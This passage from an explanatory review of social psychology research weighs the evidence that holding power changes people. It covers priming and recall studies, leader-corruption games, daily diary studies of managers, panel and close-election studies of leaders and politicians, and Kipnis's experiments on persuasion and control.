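The word puzzles that some power researchers use are clearly a form of social priming. They may reduce demand characteristics, as Sturm and Antonakis hoped, but this kind of method failed in all 52 independent attempts.

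Recall tasks fit less well into the category of priming. Participants knowingly think about power for several minutes and draw on their own lives, so the task could plausibly change how they feel. But recall studies also rely on the more doubtful assumption that an idea brought to mind by one task alters behaviour in another. The priming record does not test recall directly, but it is a good reason to distrust a recall effect until an independent team has repeated it. Independent repeats of particular power findings, such as the forehead drawing and the comparison of social with personal power, have also found smaller effects or none.

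### The defence that recall must be easy

Defenders of the recall manipulation have a more specific explanation for failed replications. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, argued that the task works only when people can easily think of an incident. They drew on a 1991 experiment in which people asked to list twelve examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves as less assertive than those asked to list six. The first group had recalled more evidence of their assertiveness, but they seem to have taken the difficulty of recalling it as a sign that they were not assertive. Someone who struggles to remember having power may likewise feel powerless.

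In three online experiments, participants recalled having or lacking power, answered an unrelated question, and then rated how hard the recall had been. One question was how acceptable it would be to break the speed limit when late for an appointment. Among people who found recall easy (one standard deviation above average), those who recalled having power rated speeding 1.34 points more acceptable on a seven-point scale than those who recalled lacking it. Among people who found recall hard, those who recalled having power rated speeding 0.70 points less acceptable, though this difference could be due to chance. The results for confidence and for disobeying a landlord were similar. In a fourth experiment, Lammers and colleagues varied the difficulty of recall by asking for two incidents or eight, and they report that ease mattered there too.

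The fourth experiment matters because in the others, people who found recall easy may simply have had more power in their lives. Participants also rated the difficulty of recall after answering the main question, so their answers could have influenced their ratings.

Ease of recall does not convincingly explain most failed replications, however. Participants generally found the task easy, with average ratings between 5.0 and 5.8 out of seven. Yet at the average level of ease, recalling power had no significant effect on disobedience or on attitudes to speeding. If the manipulation works only on people who find the task unusually easy, it will often fail in an ordinary sample.

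The speeding results also suggest that the effect may have come mostly from recalling powerlessness rather than power. Among people who had recalled lacking power, those who found recall one standard deviation easier rated speeding about 0.9 points less acceptable. Among those who had recalled having power, ease of recall made a difference of only about 0.1 points.

### Having power or lacking it

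Most studies of power cannot show whether a difference comes from having power or from lacking it. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018) reviewed 399 studies from 153 articles in *Low power individuals in social power research*. Only 17.0% compared people with high power, people with low power and a control group. Another 64.4% compared high power only with low power, and 18.6% compared just one of the two, nearly always high power, with a control group. In more than half of the high–low studies that the review could classify, researchers attributed the difference to high power, although the design could not support that conclusion.

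Suppose participants divide ten lottery tickets with a stranger. Those who recalled having power keep seven on average, and those who recalled lacking it keep five. A control group is needed to tell whether power made people greedier, because the same difference could arise if powerlessness made them less greedy.

| Tickets the control group keeps | Effect of recalling power | Effect of recalling a lack of power | Interpretation |
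|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +2 | 0 | Power makes people greedier |
| 6 | +1 | −1 | Each state accounts for half the gap |
| 7 | 0 | −2 | Lack of power makes people more generous |
| 4 | +3 | +1 | Both states make people greedier, power more so |

If the control group also keeps seven tickets, power has not made people keep more for themselves. People who feel powerless may instead be giving tickets away because they are anxious to please. The fan experiment had no control group, so its result could mean that remembering powerlessness makes people put up with a draught.

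The last row of the table is a real possibility. Schaerer and colleagues argue that any unequal relationship makes people think about what they can get out of it, whichever side they are on. In their experiments, people with low power took less action than people with high power but objectified others just as much. These results conflict with those of Gruenfeld and her colleagues, who found that others' usefulness mattered more to people with power than to people without it.

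Researchers may leave out the control group partly because including one can require many more participants. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation requires about 64 people per group. If high and low power each account for half of that difference, detecting either effect against a control group requires about 250 people per group. The control task also has to be suitable. People who write about yesterday are not in a state of zero power, since they may have given orders to a trainee or taken them from a landlord that day.

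### Giving people real power

Sturm and Antonakis think that researchers should give participants real power instead of asking them to imagine it, as in variants of the dictator game, where one player divides real money. Participants have a reason to take the choice seriously because it costs somebody money. If the researcher describes the choices neutrally and shows each person only one version of the game, a leader with three followers cannot know that other leaders have one. Participants may still feel pressure to look fair, but that pressure applies to everyone, so it cannot explain a difference between the groups.

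In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder, Antonakis and colleagues randomly assigned 162 Swiss business students to lead either one or three anonymous followers in the same room. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190, and the points were worth real money. A leader could instead give up 10 points to add 20 to each follower's pay, or gain 50 points by reducing the followers' total pay by 60. Half of the leaders could also gain 150 points by reducing the followers' total by 180. Both selfish options left the group as a whole worse off.

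Giurge and colleagues used the same payments with students at another European university. For Bendahan and colleagues' study, the table gives their model's estimate of the chance that a leader took a selfish option. For Giurge and colleagues' study, it gives the share of leaders counted as taking one.

| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
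| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

Bendahan and colleagues found that leaders with more followers took more, but Giurge and colleagues did not. Only the extra option increased selfishness in both studies. In Giurge's study, that effect lost significance in most models when the researchers included 14 leaders they had excluded because their sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity.

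Both differences could have arisen without power changing the leader. When a leader with one follower took the extra 50 points, that follower lost 60. With three followers, each lost 20, so a leader who did not want to hurt anyone badly might have found the selfish option easier to accept. The fourth option added a second way to be selfish, with a reward of 150 points, and some leaders who would have refused 50 may have accepted it.

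Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment partly answers the objection that the leaders might not have known what was fair. Before anyone had power, the students said what a responsible leader should choose, and only 3% named the selfish option. The researchers then told everyone the results. In the first five rounds, each of 168 leaders had one follower. Some leaders then gained two more followers for the next five rounds, and the fourth option for the last five. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never took a selfish option in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those whose power grew.

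Most of that change came with the fourth option. The estimated chance that a leader with growing power would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage was 20% at first, 25% with more followers, and 39% with the fourth option. The first increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Leaders who had scored higher on honesty in a personality test weeks earlier started out less selfish, but power increased their selfishness as much as other leaders'. This counts against the amplifier view, although power had a stronger effect on leaders with more testosterone, which suggests that existing differences do matter.

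The best evidence in these studies on whether power changes a person, and not just what the person can get, comes from the moral reasoning test that Giurge and colleagues gave leaders before the payout decision. All leaders read the same three dilemmas, including whether a doctor should give a patient in pain an overdose of painkillers, and ranked the considerations that mattered most. No money depended on their answers. On average, leaders gave 39% of the weight to principles of justice and the common good. The figure was about six or seven points lower for leaders with three followers than for leaders with one, a difference of roughly half a standard deviation.

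The dilemmas had nothing to do with the followers, so this result looks more like a metamorphic effect than the payouts do, but it comes from 149 leaders in one experiment. Giurge and colleagues also looked for evidence that less principled reasoning led to more selfish payouts, and they call their evidence suggestive. The link appeared in a model they built after seeing the data, and it disappeared when they adjusted for age, sex, education and work.

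### Ranking the evidence by how power was created

The table ranks the methods by how much confidence they give that power itself caused a difference between groups.

| Rank | How researchers create power | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | They randomly give people control over real money for real people | Bendahan and colleagues; Giurge and colleagues | More power also means different temptations |
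| 2 | They randomly give people control over partners whom they have invented | Kipnis's supervisors; Overbeck and Park's professors | Participants may doubt the partners or act out the role |
| 3 | They ask people to recall having power | The fan experiment; Cusack and colleagues | Participants may feel no more powerful, or may guess the hypothesis |
| 4 | They expose people to words about power | Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh's word puzzles | Independent teams have failed to replicate this kind of priming |

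The table ranks methods, not individual studies. The Stanford guards had real control over other people, but so much else differed between them and the prisoners that the study belongs well below a careful recall experiment with a control group. The table omits questionnaires such as the Sense of Power Scale, and ranks in real organisations, because researchers do not assign people's scores or ranks at random. Organisational ranks are, however, the main source of evidence on power that people hold for years.

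## Power held for months and years

Most experiments on power end within an hour, but a head of department may hold her post for fifteen years. Over that time, the effect of power could accumulate, so that each year of giving orders and hearing few objections makes her a little harsher. It could fade as she gets used to the office and the budget. Or it could come and go with how powerful she feels, disappearing, for example, when auditors have questioned her all afternoon.

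To tell these courses apart, researchers would have to follow the same people from before their promotion until long after it. Most field studies instead compare people of different ranks at one moment. Sturm and Antonakis warn that much of this work cannot rule out selection, since corrupt people may be the ones who seek power.

### How selection can imitate each course

Suppose a firm appoints 100 managers, 50 harsh and 50 considerate, and none of them changes. Each year 10% of the considerate managers leave because they dislike disciplining people, but only 2% of the harsh ones do. After ten years about 17 considerate managers and 41 harsh ones remain. Harsh managers now make up 70% of the group, up from 50%, and a researcher who compared new managers with long-serving ones would think that power makes people harsher.

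If the firm instead dismisses managers whose staff complain, the two rates of leaving might be reversed, and the share of harsh managers would fall to 30%. Managers would then seem to become less harsh over time. The effects of power can also seem to fade because firms often promote people during a good spell, when they are unusually energetic and confident, and most good spells end. A manager who becomes quieter after his promotion might have become quieter without it.

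When researchers compare a manager's behavior across days, the effect of a bad mood can look like an effect of power. A manager who arrives in a bad mood may pull rank over a late report, which reminds him that he has rank. He would be harsher on the days when he felt powerful, but the mood would have come first. Researchers can deal with this problem by randomly choosing the days on which a manager is prompted to think about power.

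### Ten days in the lives of managers

Trevor Foulk, a management researcher, and his colleagues ran a study of this kind. Foulk, Lanaj and colleagues (2018), in *Heavy is the head that wears the crown*, surveyed managers on ten consecutive workdays. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Mean Bosses Make Themselves Miserable, Too*, the participants were 108 senior business leaders on an executive MBA course, who received surveys three times a day. (*Abusing power hurts leaders, too* (2017), a press release from the University of Florida, gives the number as 116.)

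On five of the days, the managers completed word fragments, seven of which suggested words such as "boss" and "authority", and wrote a short paragraph about a time they had been powerful. On the other five, the words were neutral and the paragraph was about a neutral experience. In the afternoon they reported whether they had yelled, sworn or been rude to anyone at work, and whether anyone had been rude to them. Late in the evening they reported how relaxed they felt.

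On power days, managers reported behaving more abusively and experiencing more rudeness from other people. On days when they had behaved abusively or felt badly treated, they found it harder to relax at home and felt less competent, respected and autonomous. In an article for LSE Business Review, Foulk calls this a "hangover" from feeling powerful.

He attributes both daytime findings to social distance. A manager who feels distant from his colleagues takes less care over how he speaks to them and expects them to try harder to please him, so he may take an ordinary reply as an insult. But his colleagues may really have been ruder, because he had been rude to them first. The managers reported both kinds of behaviour in the same survey, so it is hard to tell which came first.

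The study's main strength is that it compares each manager with himself, so a manager's bad temper cannot explain why he is more abusive on power days. It also has a neutral condition, which most research on power lacks, so the extra abuse can't be due to feeling powerless on the other days.

Most of the weaknesses come from how the study made managers feel powerful. Foulk and colleagues combined word priming with the recall manipulation, and both have a poor record of replication. Every manager also did both versions, and after a few days some may have noticed that the researchers kept asking about power. But guessing the hypothesis would not obviously lead managers to report shouting at their staff.

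The managers reported their own behavior, and nobody asked their staff. If power disinhibits people, it might make them more willing to admit rudeness as well as more likely to be rude. A manager could then behave the same way on all ten days but report more abuse on the five when he felt powerful. Reports from the people he worked with would settle this.

The evening findings are less certain than the daytime ones because the researchers randomly assigned the feeling of power but not the abuse. A manager who loses a large client may snap at his assistant and then lie awake that night, but he would lie awake even if he had been polite. Such bad days should be about as common on power days as on control days, so they do not explain why power days had more abuse, but they could explain why abuse was followed by worse evenings.

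Managers who scored high on agreeableness, the tendency to value getting along with others, reacted much less to the power tasks, as the amplifier view would predict. An average for all managers therefore understates the effect on the less agreeable ones.

The managers in Foulk and colleagues' study already held real authority, yet a few minutes of writing about power still seemed to change their day. Having rank is evidently not the same as thinking about it, which favours the idea that the effects of power come and go. But the study lasted only ten days, so it cannot show whether feeling powerful has the same effect on the three-hundredth day as on the third.

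Foulk has suggested that the effect might limit itself, because a leader who is abusive and feels bad about it at home may come to work feeling less powerful the next day and behave better. Kipnis's loop reinforces itself, since control lowers a manager's opinion of his staff, which leads to more control. Both loops could operate in the same manager, who might treat his staff better the day after mistreating them and still think a little less of them each year.

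### How often people feel powerful

Foulk and colleagues prompted the feeling of power, but Pamela Smith and Wilhelm Hofmann wanted to know how often it arises without a prompt. For *Power in everyday life* (2016), they surveyed 210 American adults five times a day for three days and received 2,502 responses, about four-fifths of the possible total. Eighty-three percent of participants reported at least one moment in which power mattered, and almost half were in a high-power position at some point.

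People's sense of power depended more on the situation than on the person. A shop assistant may take orders from a supervisor at work and set a child's bedtime at home. Medical Xpress' *How individuals experience the psychological effects of power and powerlessness* (2016) quotes Smith as saying that participants sometimes felt powerful even when someone had power over them. She also says moments of powerlessness were more common than moments in a high position.

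These results complicate the usual contrast between momentary and chronic power. A person's rank may stay the same for years while their feeling of power rises and falls several times a day. If that feeling causes most of power's effects, as Wei and Jiao's meta-analysis suggests, then a senior position may matter mainly because it makes people feel powerful more often. A chief executive would feel powerful more often than her assistant, but each such moment might affect them in the same way.

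Smith and Hofmann found some of the effects on mood, thinking and relationships that theories of power predict, but low power had stronger effects than high power, and people felt more responsible in moments of higher power. This sense of responsibility supports Tost's claim that power can bring a sense of obligation. People who feel responsible may not act responsibly, though, and a parent who answers a survey while minding a toddler has an unusually clear reason to feel responsible.

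The researchers did not assign anyone to these moments, so a good mood may have made people feel powerful rather than the reverse. The participants were also ordinary adults, few of whom could have controlled many people's livelihoods. The study shows how power is spread through everyday life, but not what happens to someone who runs a company.

### Rank and the sense of power

Studies of actual rank have produced less consistent results than studies of the feeling of power. In Phillips and Guinote's study, hotel managers paid less attention than their subordinates to details specific to a job candidate. This is consistent with rank making people rely on stereotypes, but hotels may also promote staff who judge quickly. A single comparison of two ranks also cannot show whether the managers' inattention began in their first month or grew over ten years. Comparing new managers with experienced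 ones would help, if researchers also tracked those who left.

Couples are a useful test because partners have power over each other for years and see the consequences. Körner (2023), in *Advances on Personal Sense of Power*, measured both the positions partners held and their sense of power. Sense of power predicted relationship quality better than position did. When people felt more powerful, the relationship was better for both them and their partners. In couples from Germany and Israel, people who felt more powerful were more forgiving, and so were their partners. Self-esteem accounted for part of the link.

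Körner measured whether people felt able to get their way, while Kipnis and his colleagues measured how people got it. That difference may explain why this result looks like the opposite of what Kipnis's group found in 1976, when people who controlled their partners with strong means of influence thought less of them. A woman who says "my husband listens to me" may feel able to get her way without needing to threaten him.

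Under Emerson's rule, two spouses who depend heavily on each other each have a great deal of power over the other, but neither has an advantage. Both can feel powerful at once, unlike a supervisor and a worker he can easily replace. Körner's happier couples may also owe some of their happiness to this balance, in which case his results are weak evidence about one-sided power.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. People in good relationships learn that their partner will take their wishes seriously, so they come to feel influential. Couples who make each other feel powerless may separate before a researcher can recruit them, which would make power appear more benign in the couples who remain.

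### Before and after promotion

Surveys that follow the same people for years can avoid some of these problems. *Longitudinal bidirectional associations between personality and becoming a leader* (Asselmann, Holst and Specht, 2023) used one such survey, the German Socio-Economic Panel, to compare 2,683 people who became leaders with 33,663 who did not. The study examined personality before and after the leaders took up their posts.

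Much of the difference between leaders and other people existed before the leaders gained power. Future leaders were already more extraverted, open, emotionally stable, conscientious and willing to take risks than other people. They also trusted others more and felt more in control of their lives. Researchers who compared only sitting leaders with everyone else could easily have attributed these differences to power.

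As the promotion approached, future leaders became even more extraverted, open and willing to take risks, especially the men. SC Women Lead's *Two Personality Traits Predict Future Leaders* reports that after the promotion, new leaders became less extraverted, less willing to take risks and less conscientious. Adlershof's *Zur Führung wird man nicht geboren*, a German press notice, says that these traits returned to their starting level, while self-esteem rose over the long term.

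Under approach-inhibition theory, new leaders should have become more outgoing and readier to take risks, but they did not. This may be because a new post brings scrutiny and blame along with authority, as it did for the military officers who avoided hard decisions. People may also behave boldly while trying to get promoted and stop once they succeed.

The traits had risen before the promotion, so the promotion did not cause the rise, and the later return to the starting level cannot be people getting used to their new power. The pattern looks more like a good period that ended, although people may also have taken on informal authority in the years before they got the title.

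The long-term rise in self-esteem is closer to what Kipnis had expected of his supervisors but did not find. An afternoon with invented workers may have been too short to raise it. Or self-esteem may grow with the salary and respect of a senior post rather than with control over people.

Two other studies, reported in *Can becoming a leader change your personality*, matched people promoted to leadership with others who had been about as likely to be promoted but were not, and surveyed both groups three times. Promotion led to a small increase in conscientiousness. The researchers attribute this to the demands of the role, since planning other people's work requires a person to become more organised.

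Asselmann and colleagues found that conscientiousness fell after promotion, so even the direction of the effect is in doubt. Matching makes a comparison fairer only on the characteristics the researchers measured. If a firm promoted people because they were already becoming more dependable, and the early signs didn't show up in the surveys, the promotion would seem to have caused the improvement.

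The same caution applies to happiness. Leaders tend to report higher well-being than other people, either because happier people become leaders or because leading makes people happier. Asselmann and Specht (2023) examined both explanations in *Climbing the Career Ladder Does Not Make You Happy* and argued against the second.

None of these surveys measured how leaders treated the people under them. A leader could score the same on extraversion for twenty years while he gradually stopped listening to his staff. So the evidence counts against a large general change in personality, but it hardly tests Kipnis's claims that powerholders devalue the people they control and distance themselves from them.

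### Politicians who barely won

Close elections provide a better comparison. Suppose one candidate wins a seat with 1,012 votes and a rival loses with 1,005. Rain in one village might have reversed the result, so across many such contests narrow winners and narrow losers should be much alike in ambition, honesty and everything else. If they later behave differently, the most likely reason is that one group has held office. Researchers call this method a regression discontinuity design because they look for a jump in behaviour at the threshold between losing and winning.

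*Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians*, by Daniel Enemark and his colleagues, compared politicians in Zambia who had narrowly won an election with those who had narrowly lost. The politicians played games that measure reciprocity, the tendency to return what one receives, and the results showed that holding office increased it.

This is the most convincing evidence from outside the laboratory that holding a position of power changes the holder, but it does not show that the change is for the better. The researchers point out that politicians use reciprocity when they trade votes or serve constituents who supported them, but also when they repay a bribe with a contract. Learning to return favours could make an office-holder a more reliable ally, but also more likely to repay a bribe.

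The cause of the change is harder to identify, because office brings practice in bargaining, a network of people who expect favours, and status, as well as control over others. Defeat may also have made some of the losers less willing to cooperate, so the comparison has the same difficulty as experiments that contrast high power only with low power. It also does not show whether the effect grows with each year in the post, because it compares people who have held office with people who have not.

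*Private Returns to Public Office*, a study of Indian politicians by Fisman, Schulz and Vig, found something closer to ordinary corruption. It used the asset disclosures that India has required from election candidates since 2003 to compare winners with runners-up, including in a set of very close contests. Winners' assets grew 3 to 6 percentage points a year faster. If a runner-up's $100,000 grows by 10% a year, it reaches about $161,000 in five years, while a winner's $100,000 growing by 15% reaches about $201,000.

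The advantage came from members of the Council of Ministers, whose assets grew 13 to 29 points faster than those of candidates who had lost. This fits the idea that more power leads to more self-serving conduct. But a close vote decides who enters parliament, not who becomes a minister. Ambitious or well-connected people may be more likely to get a ministry and also better at making money, which could explain some of the difference. Even if holding office caused the whole difference, it might have given ministers new opportunities without changing their character.

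The type of office matters as well as the amount of power. Portmann, Stadelmann and Eichenberger (2017) followed Swiss politicians who moved from the lower to the upper house of parliament between 1996 and 2014. The public expects members of the upper house to stay closer to their constituents' wishes and resist party pressure, and the politicians changed in both ways after they moved. Differences in character do not explain the shift, because these were the same people before and after. Portmann and colleagues think the incentives of the new office caused it.

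### Hubris syndrome

The strongest claim that power changes people over years concerns a handful of national leaders. In 2009 David Owen, a physician and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed in the journal *Brain* that some leaders acquire a "hubris syndrome". They listed 14 signs, including excessive confidence in their own judgement, contempt for advice, and a belief that they answer to history or God rather than to colleagues. The diagnosis required at least three signs.

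Owen and Davidson described hubris syndrome as a condition that power brings on, particularly when a leader has had great success and held power for years with few constraints. They said it usually goes away when the leader loses power, unlike a lifelong personality disorder such as narcissism. Their account is a clear example of power's effects accumulating over time.

The evidence comes from biographical accounts of American presidents and British prime ministers over about a century. Such accounts can show that a leader's conduct changed in office, and they contain details that a questionnaire would miss. But biographers know how a leader's decisions turned out, so they may describe the same confidence as conviction if a war succeeded and as hubris if it failed.

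The cases cannot show how often power has this effect, because very few people lead a country and those who do had to be unusually sure of themselves to get the job. They also cannot easily show that power was the cause. A prime minister in her tenth year is older and more tired than when she started, and she may have lost the colleagues who used to argue with her. Staying in office for ten years may also require the same confidence that counts as a symptom in the diagnosis.

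A better test would use the prediction that the syndrome goes away once a leader loses power. Judges who did not know the dates could rate a leader's letters or speeches from before, during and after office. If hubris rose with years in power and fell after a defeat, neither lifelong arrogance nor ageing would explain the pattern well. Advisers leaving and later returning could still be the cause, though Owen and Davidson might count their absence as part of unconstrained power.

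### What a brief experiment resembles

When a researcher appoints an undergraduate as manager, the undergraduate has just gained power. *Redefining power in social psychology*, the introduction to a collection of papers, describes a new scale for measuring this experience of gaining or losing power. Bartholomaeus and her colleagues distinguish the experience from how powerful a person generally feels. Experimental manipulations aim to create such a shift, but a manager in her ninth year has usually not had one for a long time. The experiments should therefore be a better guide to her first week in the job, or to the day after a reorganisation doubles her staff, than to her ninth year.

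In a few cases, momentary and chronic power are associated with the same result. In *Social Power Increases Interoceptive Accuracy*, participants made to feel powerful were about 11.5 points more accurate than a control group at detecting signals from their own bodies. Participants had also rated their general sense of power two weeks earlier, and each extra point on that scale was associated with 5.9 points more accuracy. Körner likewise found that both a lasting sense of power and momentary power in a role scenario were associated with a more positive body image.

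These outcomes concern how people see themselves, and findings that agree on them may not agree on how people treat others. A feeling of confidence might last as long as someone holds the post, whereas rudeness brings complaints, resignations and bad evenings at home that could teach a manager to stop. Rudeness could also become a habit if nobody dares to complain. Short experiments end too soon to show either change.

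Researchers could use the daily method to find out whether managers get used to power or its effect accumulates. They could repeat Foulk's ten-day study with the same managers in their first month, second year and fifth year, and ask both the managers and their staff how each day had gone. If managers get used to power, the prompt should have less effect each time. If the effect accumulates, the staff should report worse treatment in the fifth year, even on days without a prompt.

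## Whether control corrupts when nobody suffers

A choir conductor whose singers enjoy following her directs people without hurting them, and a crane driver controls a machine more completely than any manager controls a department. If control itself changes people, the conductor should show some of the changes, and perhaps the crane driver should too. If the changes come from hurting people and getting used to it, neither of them should. A manager's staff can report whether he treats them worse in his fifth year than in his first, but a crane driver has no staff who could report such a change.

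### Three ways for control to be harmless

Control is harmless in fact when nobody suffers from it. The powerholder may also believe that it is harmless, rightly or wrongly, or believe that the target has no mind and so cannot care what is done to it. An angler may wrongly believe that a hooked fish feels nothing, while the participants in Milgram's obedience experiments believed that they were hurting a stranger who actually received no shocks.

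What happens to a target can change the powerholder only through what the powerholder notices or believes. A supervisor who thinks he has cut a man's wages is in the same state of mind whether or not the man exists. The workers in Kipnis's 1972 experiment were invented, so none were harmed, but the supervisors believed they were real. The experiment suggests that devaluation does not need a real victim, but not that it would persist if the supervisors knew the workers were invented.

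The experiments with paper aeroplanes and baseball problems come closer to testing control that the powerholder believes is harmless, since the leaders had little reason to think the work hurt anyone. Autocratic leaders thought less of their groups in the aeroplane experiment, but not in Festa's larger one.

Here too, "control" can mean either personal control, which needs no target, or control over a target, which means getting someone or something else to behave as one wishes. A potter controls her clay completely but, by Emerson's rule, has no social power over it. She gains more say over her own work. Complete control over a mindless target may therefore be more like personal control than like being someone's boss.

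### Control over one's own life

People in high positions usually have both power over others and control over their own lives, so it is hard to tell which one matters. *Power Corrupts, but Control Does Not* (Cislak, Cichocka and colleagues, 2018) separated the two statistically in three surveys. People rated their power over others, their control over their own lives, and either their verbal aggression or their readiness to profit at other people's expense (exploitativeness).

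Each figure in the table shows how many points the antisocial tendency rises with one extra point of power over others, or of personal control, when the other measure stays the same. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Participants | Tendency | Power over others | Personal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 793 Polish adults | Verbal aggression | 0.21 (0.14 to 0.29) | −0.17 (−0.26 to −0.08) |
| 445 American employees | Exploitativeness | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19) | −0.12 (−0.24 to 0.00) |
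| 557 Polish employees | Both combined | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.27) | −0.31 (−0.47 to −0.12) |

People with more power over others described themselves as more antisocial, and people with more personal control described themselves as less so. The link with personal control narrowly missed statistical significance among the American employees.

The benefit of personal control is almost invisible until the analysis holds power constant. In the first survey, personal control had a correlation of only 0.01 with verbal aggression, while power over others had a correlation of 0.18. But the two kinds of control had a correlation of 0.44 with each other, so people with a lot of personal control also tended to have the power that goes with aggression. The standard formula for two predictors removes this overlap:

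(0.01 − 0.44 × 0.18) / (1 − 0.44²) ≈ −0.09

The same formula gives about 0.22 for power over others. These are standardised slopes. Cislak and colleagues' own model, which also allows for imprecise measurement, gives −0.20 for personal control and 0.28 for power over others. In both analyses, personal control goes with less aggression, but the strength of the relation depends a good deal on the model.

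In the third survey, Cislak and colleagues recruited employees from the bottom, middle and top of organisations to see what happens when both kinds of control rise with rank. Top managers scored 2.65 points higher than line employees on power over others, which at 0.16 per point predicts about 0.42 more on antisocial tendencies. They also scored 0.89 points higher on personal control, which at −0.31 per point predicts about 0.27 less. The overall gap in antisocial tendencies was 0.24, which narrowly missed significance, and the 0.10 of it that the two kinds of control don't explain could easily be chance. A study that recorded only rank would have found little sign of corruption.

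This may help explain why rank has weak and inconsistent effects in other research, but the surveys can't show that either kind of control causes anything. Cislak and colleagues acknowledge that people with antisocial tendencies may feel more powerful over others and less in control of their own lives. The questions also overlap. One statement about aggression was "I can't help getting into arguments when people disagree with me". Anyone who agrees with it is admitting to a lack of control, so some negative relation with personal control is almost inevitable.

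The measure of power is also broader than power over people, since in the second and third surveys it included influence over decisions in the organisation, which an accountant who manages nobody might have. And participants described how they behave in general, not how they treat the people under them.

Cislak and colleagues present their results as a challenge to Kipnis. They say he blamed the bad effects of power on the powerholder's internal locus of control, the belief that what happens depends on oneself. But their survey questions were about people's control over their own lives, while Kipnis was concerned with a supervisor's belief that he controls what a worker does. A person can feel in control of her own life without believing that she controls anyone else's, so the surveys don't test Kipnis's claim about compliant targets. They do suggest that control over only one's own life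 is unlikely to make people nastier.

### Freedom from others

Cislak and colleagues thought it would be difficult to give people a high position in an experiment and evoke only one kind of control. Lammers, Stoker and Stapel had tried something similar in *Differentiating Social and Personal Power* by asking people to recall one kind of power or the other. They defined personal power as freedom from other people's influence. They expected it to increase stereotyping because an independent person has little need to look closely at others, and expected social power to reduce stereotyping because it reminds people that they and others depend on each other.

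This is nearly the reverse of what Cislak and colleagues would expect. They suggest that power over others should increase stereotyping, insofar as stereotyping is a way of treating people badly, and that personal control should reduce it. They also cite experiments in which people who lacked personal control stereotyped more. The two teams may be describing different things, since a widow whose neighbours cook and shop for her can feel in control of her life while still depending on them. A manager who knows his staff well may still shout at them, so stereotyping is also distinct from hostility.

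The larger repeat, *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*, found a weaker difference in stereotyping between the two kinds of power and no effect on approach. Diederik Stapel, one of the original researchers, later admitted inventing data in other studies, which is another reason to give the independent repeat more weight.

Members of the original team replied in *Social and Personal Power* that the new results largely supported theirs. They attributed the weaker effect on stereotyping to an unreliable measure and the missing effect on approach to changed instructions. They also counted the similar levels of approach produced by the two kinds of power as a success. This is weak evidence of a successful replication, because two manipulations that do nothing would also produce similar levels. Their claim that the stereotyping data are compatible with a medium-sized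 effect is better supported, but the data are also compatible with no difference from the control group.

If the original result were right, someone could become less attentive to other people just by no longer needing them, without controlling or hurting anyone. The evidence is one small study and one partly successful replication, and the method has a poor record.

### Getting someone to comply

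Kipnis thought that the experience of making someone comply changes the powerholder. He looked for this effect in settings where nobody was being cruel. *Unanticipated consequences of using behavior technology* (Kipnis, 1993) reviewed research on behaviour technologies, meaning systematic techniques for changing what people do, mostly by controlling their responses. The research came from leadership training, attitude change, psychotherapy and the division of work into routines. Kipnis argued that people who use such techniques come to see the people they influence as less autonomous, and therefore think less of them.

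Psychotherapy is the most informative of these settings because a therapist normally believes she is helping. If she uses a technique that steers her client step by step and he recovers, she may credit the technique and doubt that he could have recovered without it. She would see her control as harmless, and it probably would be, but it could still lower her opinion of him.

The routinisation of work is a more doubtful case, because a worker who has to follow a script does have less autonomy. A supervisor who notices this is mistaken only if she concludes that the worker is incapable of more.

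Experiments on persuasion are a better test because the researchers can decide what means people use. O'Neal, Kipnis and Craig (1994), in *Effects on the Persuader of Employing a Coercive Influence Technique*, asked psychology students to talk someone into attending a campus meeting about the foreign-language requirement. The other person was working for the researchers, and always seemed to comply. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of three techniques:

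- Foot-in-the-door, in which the persuader first gets agreement to something small and then asks for more.
- Door-in-the-face, in which the persuader first asks for far too much and then retreats to the real request.
- Rational argument.

Students who used either of the first two techniques rated the target's thinking ability lower and enjoyed the process less than students who used rational argument. Results for the first two techniques did not differ.

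In the 1972 experiment, a low opinion of the workers might have come before the attempts to influence them. Here the researchers assigned the technique at random, so a student's prior opinion can't explain why he used it. The students controlled what the target did but nothing the target needed, such as pay or a job, so they had hardly any power in Emerson's sense. They also had little reason to think they were doing harm, since the worst that could happen was a dull meeting.

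"Coercive" is a strong word for these techniques, and the lower ratings have an innocent explanation. A persuader has reason to rate someone who agreed after hearing good arguments above someone who gave in to a trick, because only the first has shown that she can follow an argument. That doesn't justify deciding that the second can't think. Guilt might matter as well, because the students who used tricks enjoyed themselves less, and it is easier to feel all right about tricking someone who seems unintelligent.

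The experiment also had no group that influenced nobody, so it can't rule out that the arguments raised students' opinion of the target and the tricks did not lower it, in which case control would not have corrupted anyone.

### What persuaders think of themselves

Rind and Kipnis (1999), in *Changes in Self-Perceptions as a Result of Successfully Persuading Others*, made the target's compliance more striking, because the meeting now favoured a cause that the student supported and the target opposed. Some students used rational arguments, some authority and others door-in-the-face. All succeeded, again because the target was an accomplice.

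The students who had argued rationally described themselves as intelligent and friendly, while those who had used authority described themselves as dominant and unfriendly. Those who had used door-in-the-face described themselves as submissive, perhaps because the technique requires the persuader to accept a refusal and back down. The technique also changed what students thought of the target, as it had in the earlier experiment.

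The students who used authority seem to have seen that they had been unpleasant, so this form of power did not simply make people pleased with themselves. This is some evidence against the idea that powerholders lose sight of their own conduct, but an afternoon may be too short for that to happen. A student who pulls rank once notices it, but a sergeant who does it forty times a day may not.

Rind and Kipnis recommended ethical safeguards on controlling and deceptive techniques because using them can lead people to devalue both themselves and others. Neither experiment shows how long the devaluation lasts or whether it extends beyond the one target. Kipnis worked on both experiments, so the support for his theory comes largely from his own group, which gives more weight to Festa's failure to find an effect.

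Still, these are the best experiments on control that the controller has little reason to think harmful. They suggest that a controller's opinion of the target can fall even when nobody suffers, as long as the controller gets compliance by bypassing the target's judgement. The students also believed that the target was a person with a mind of her own.

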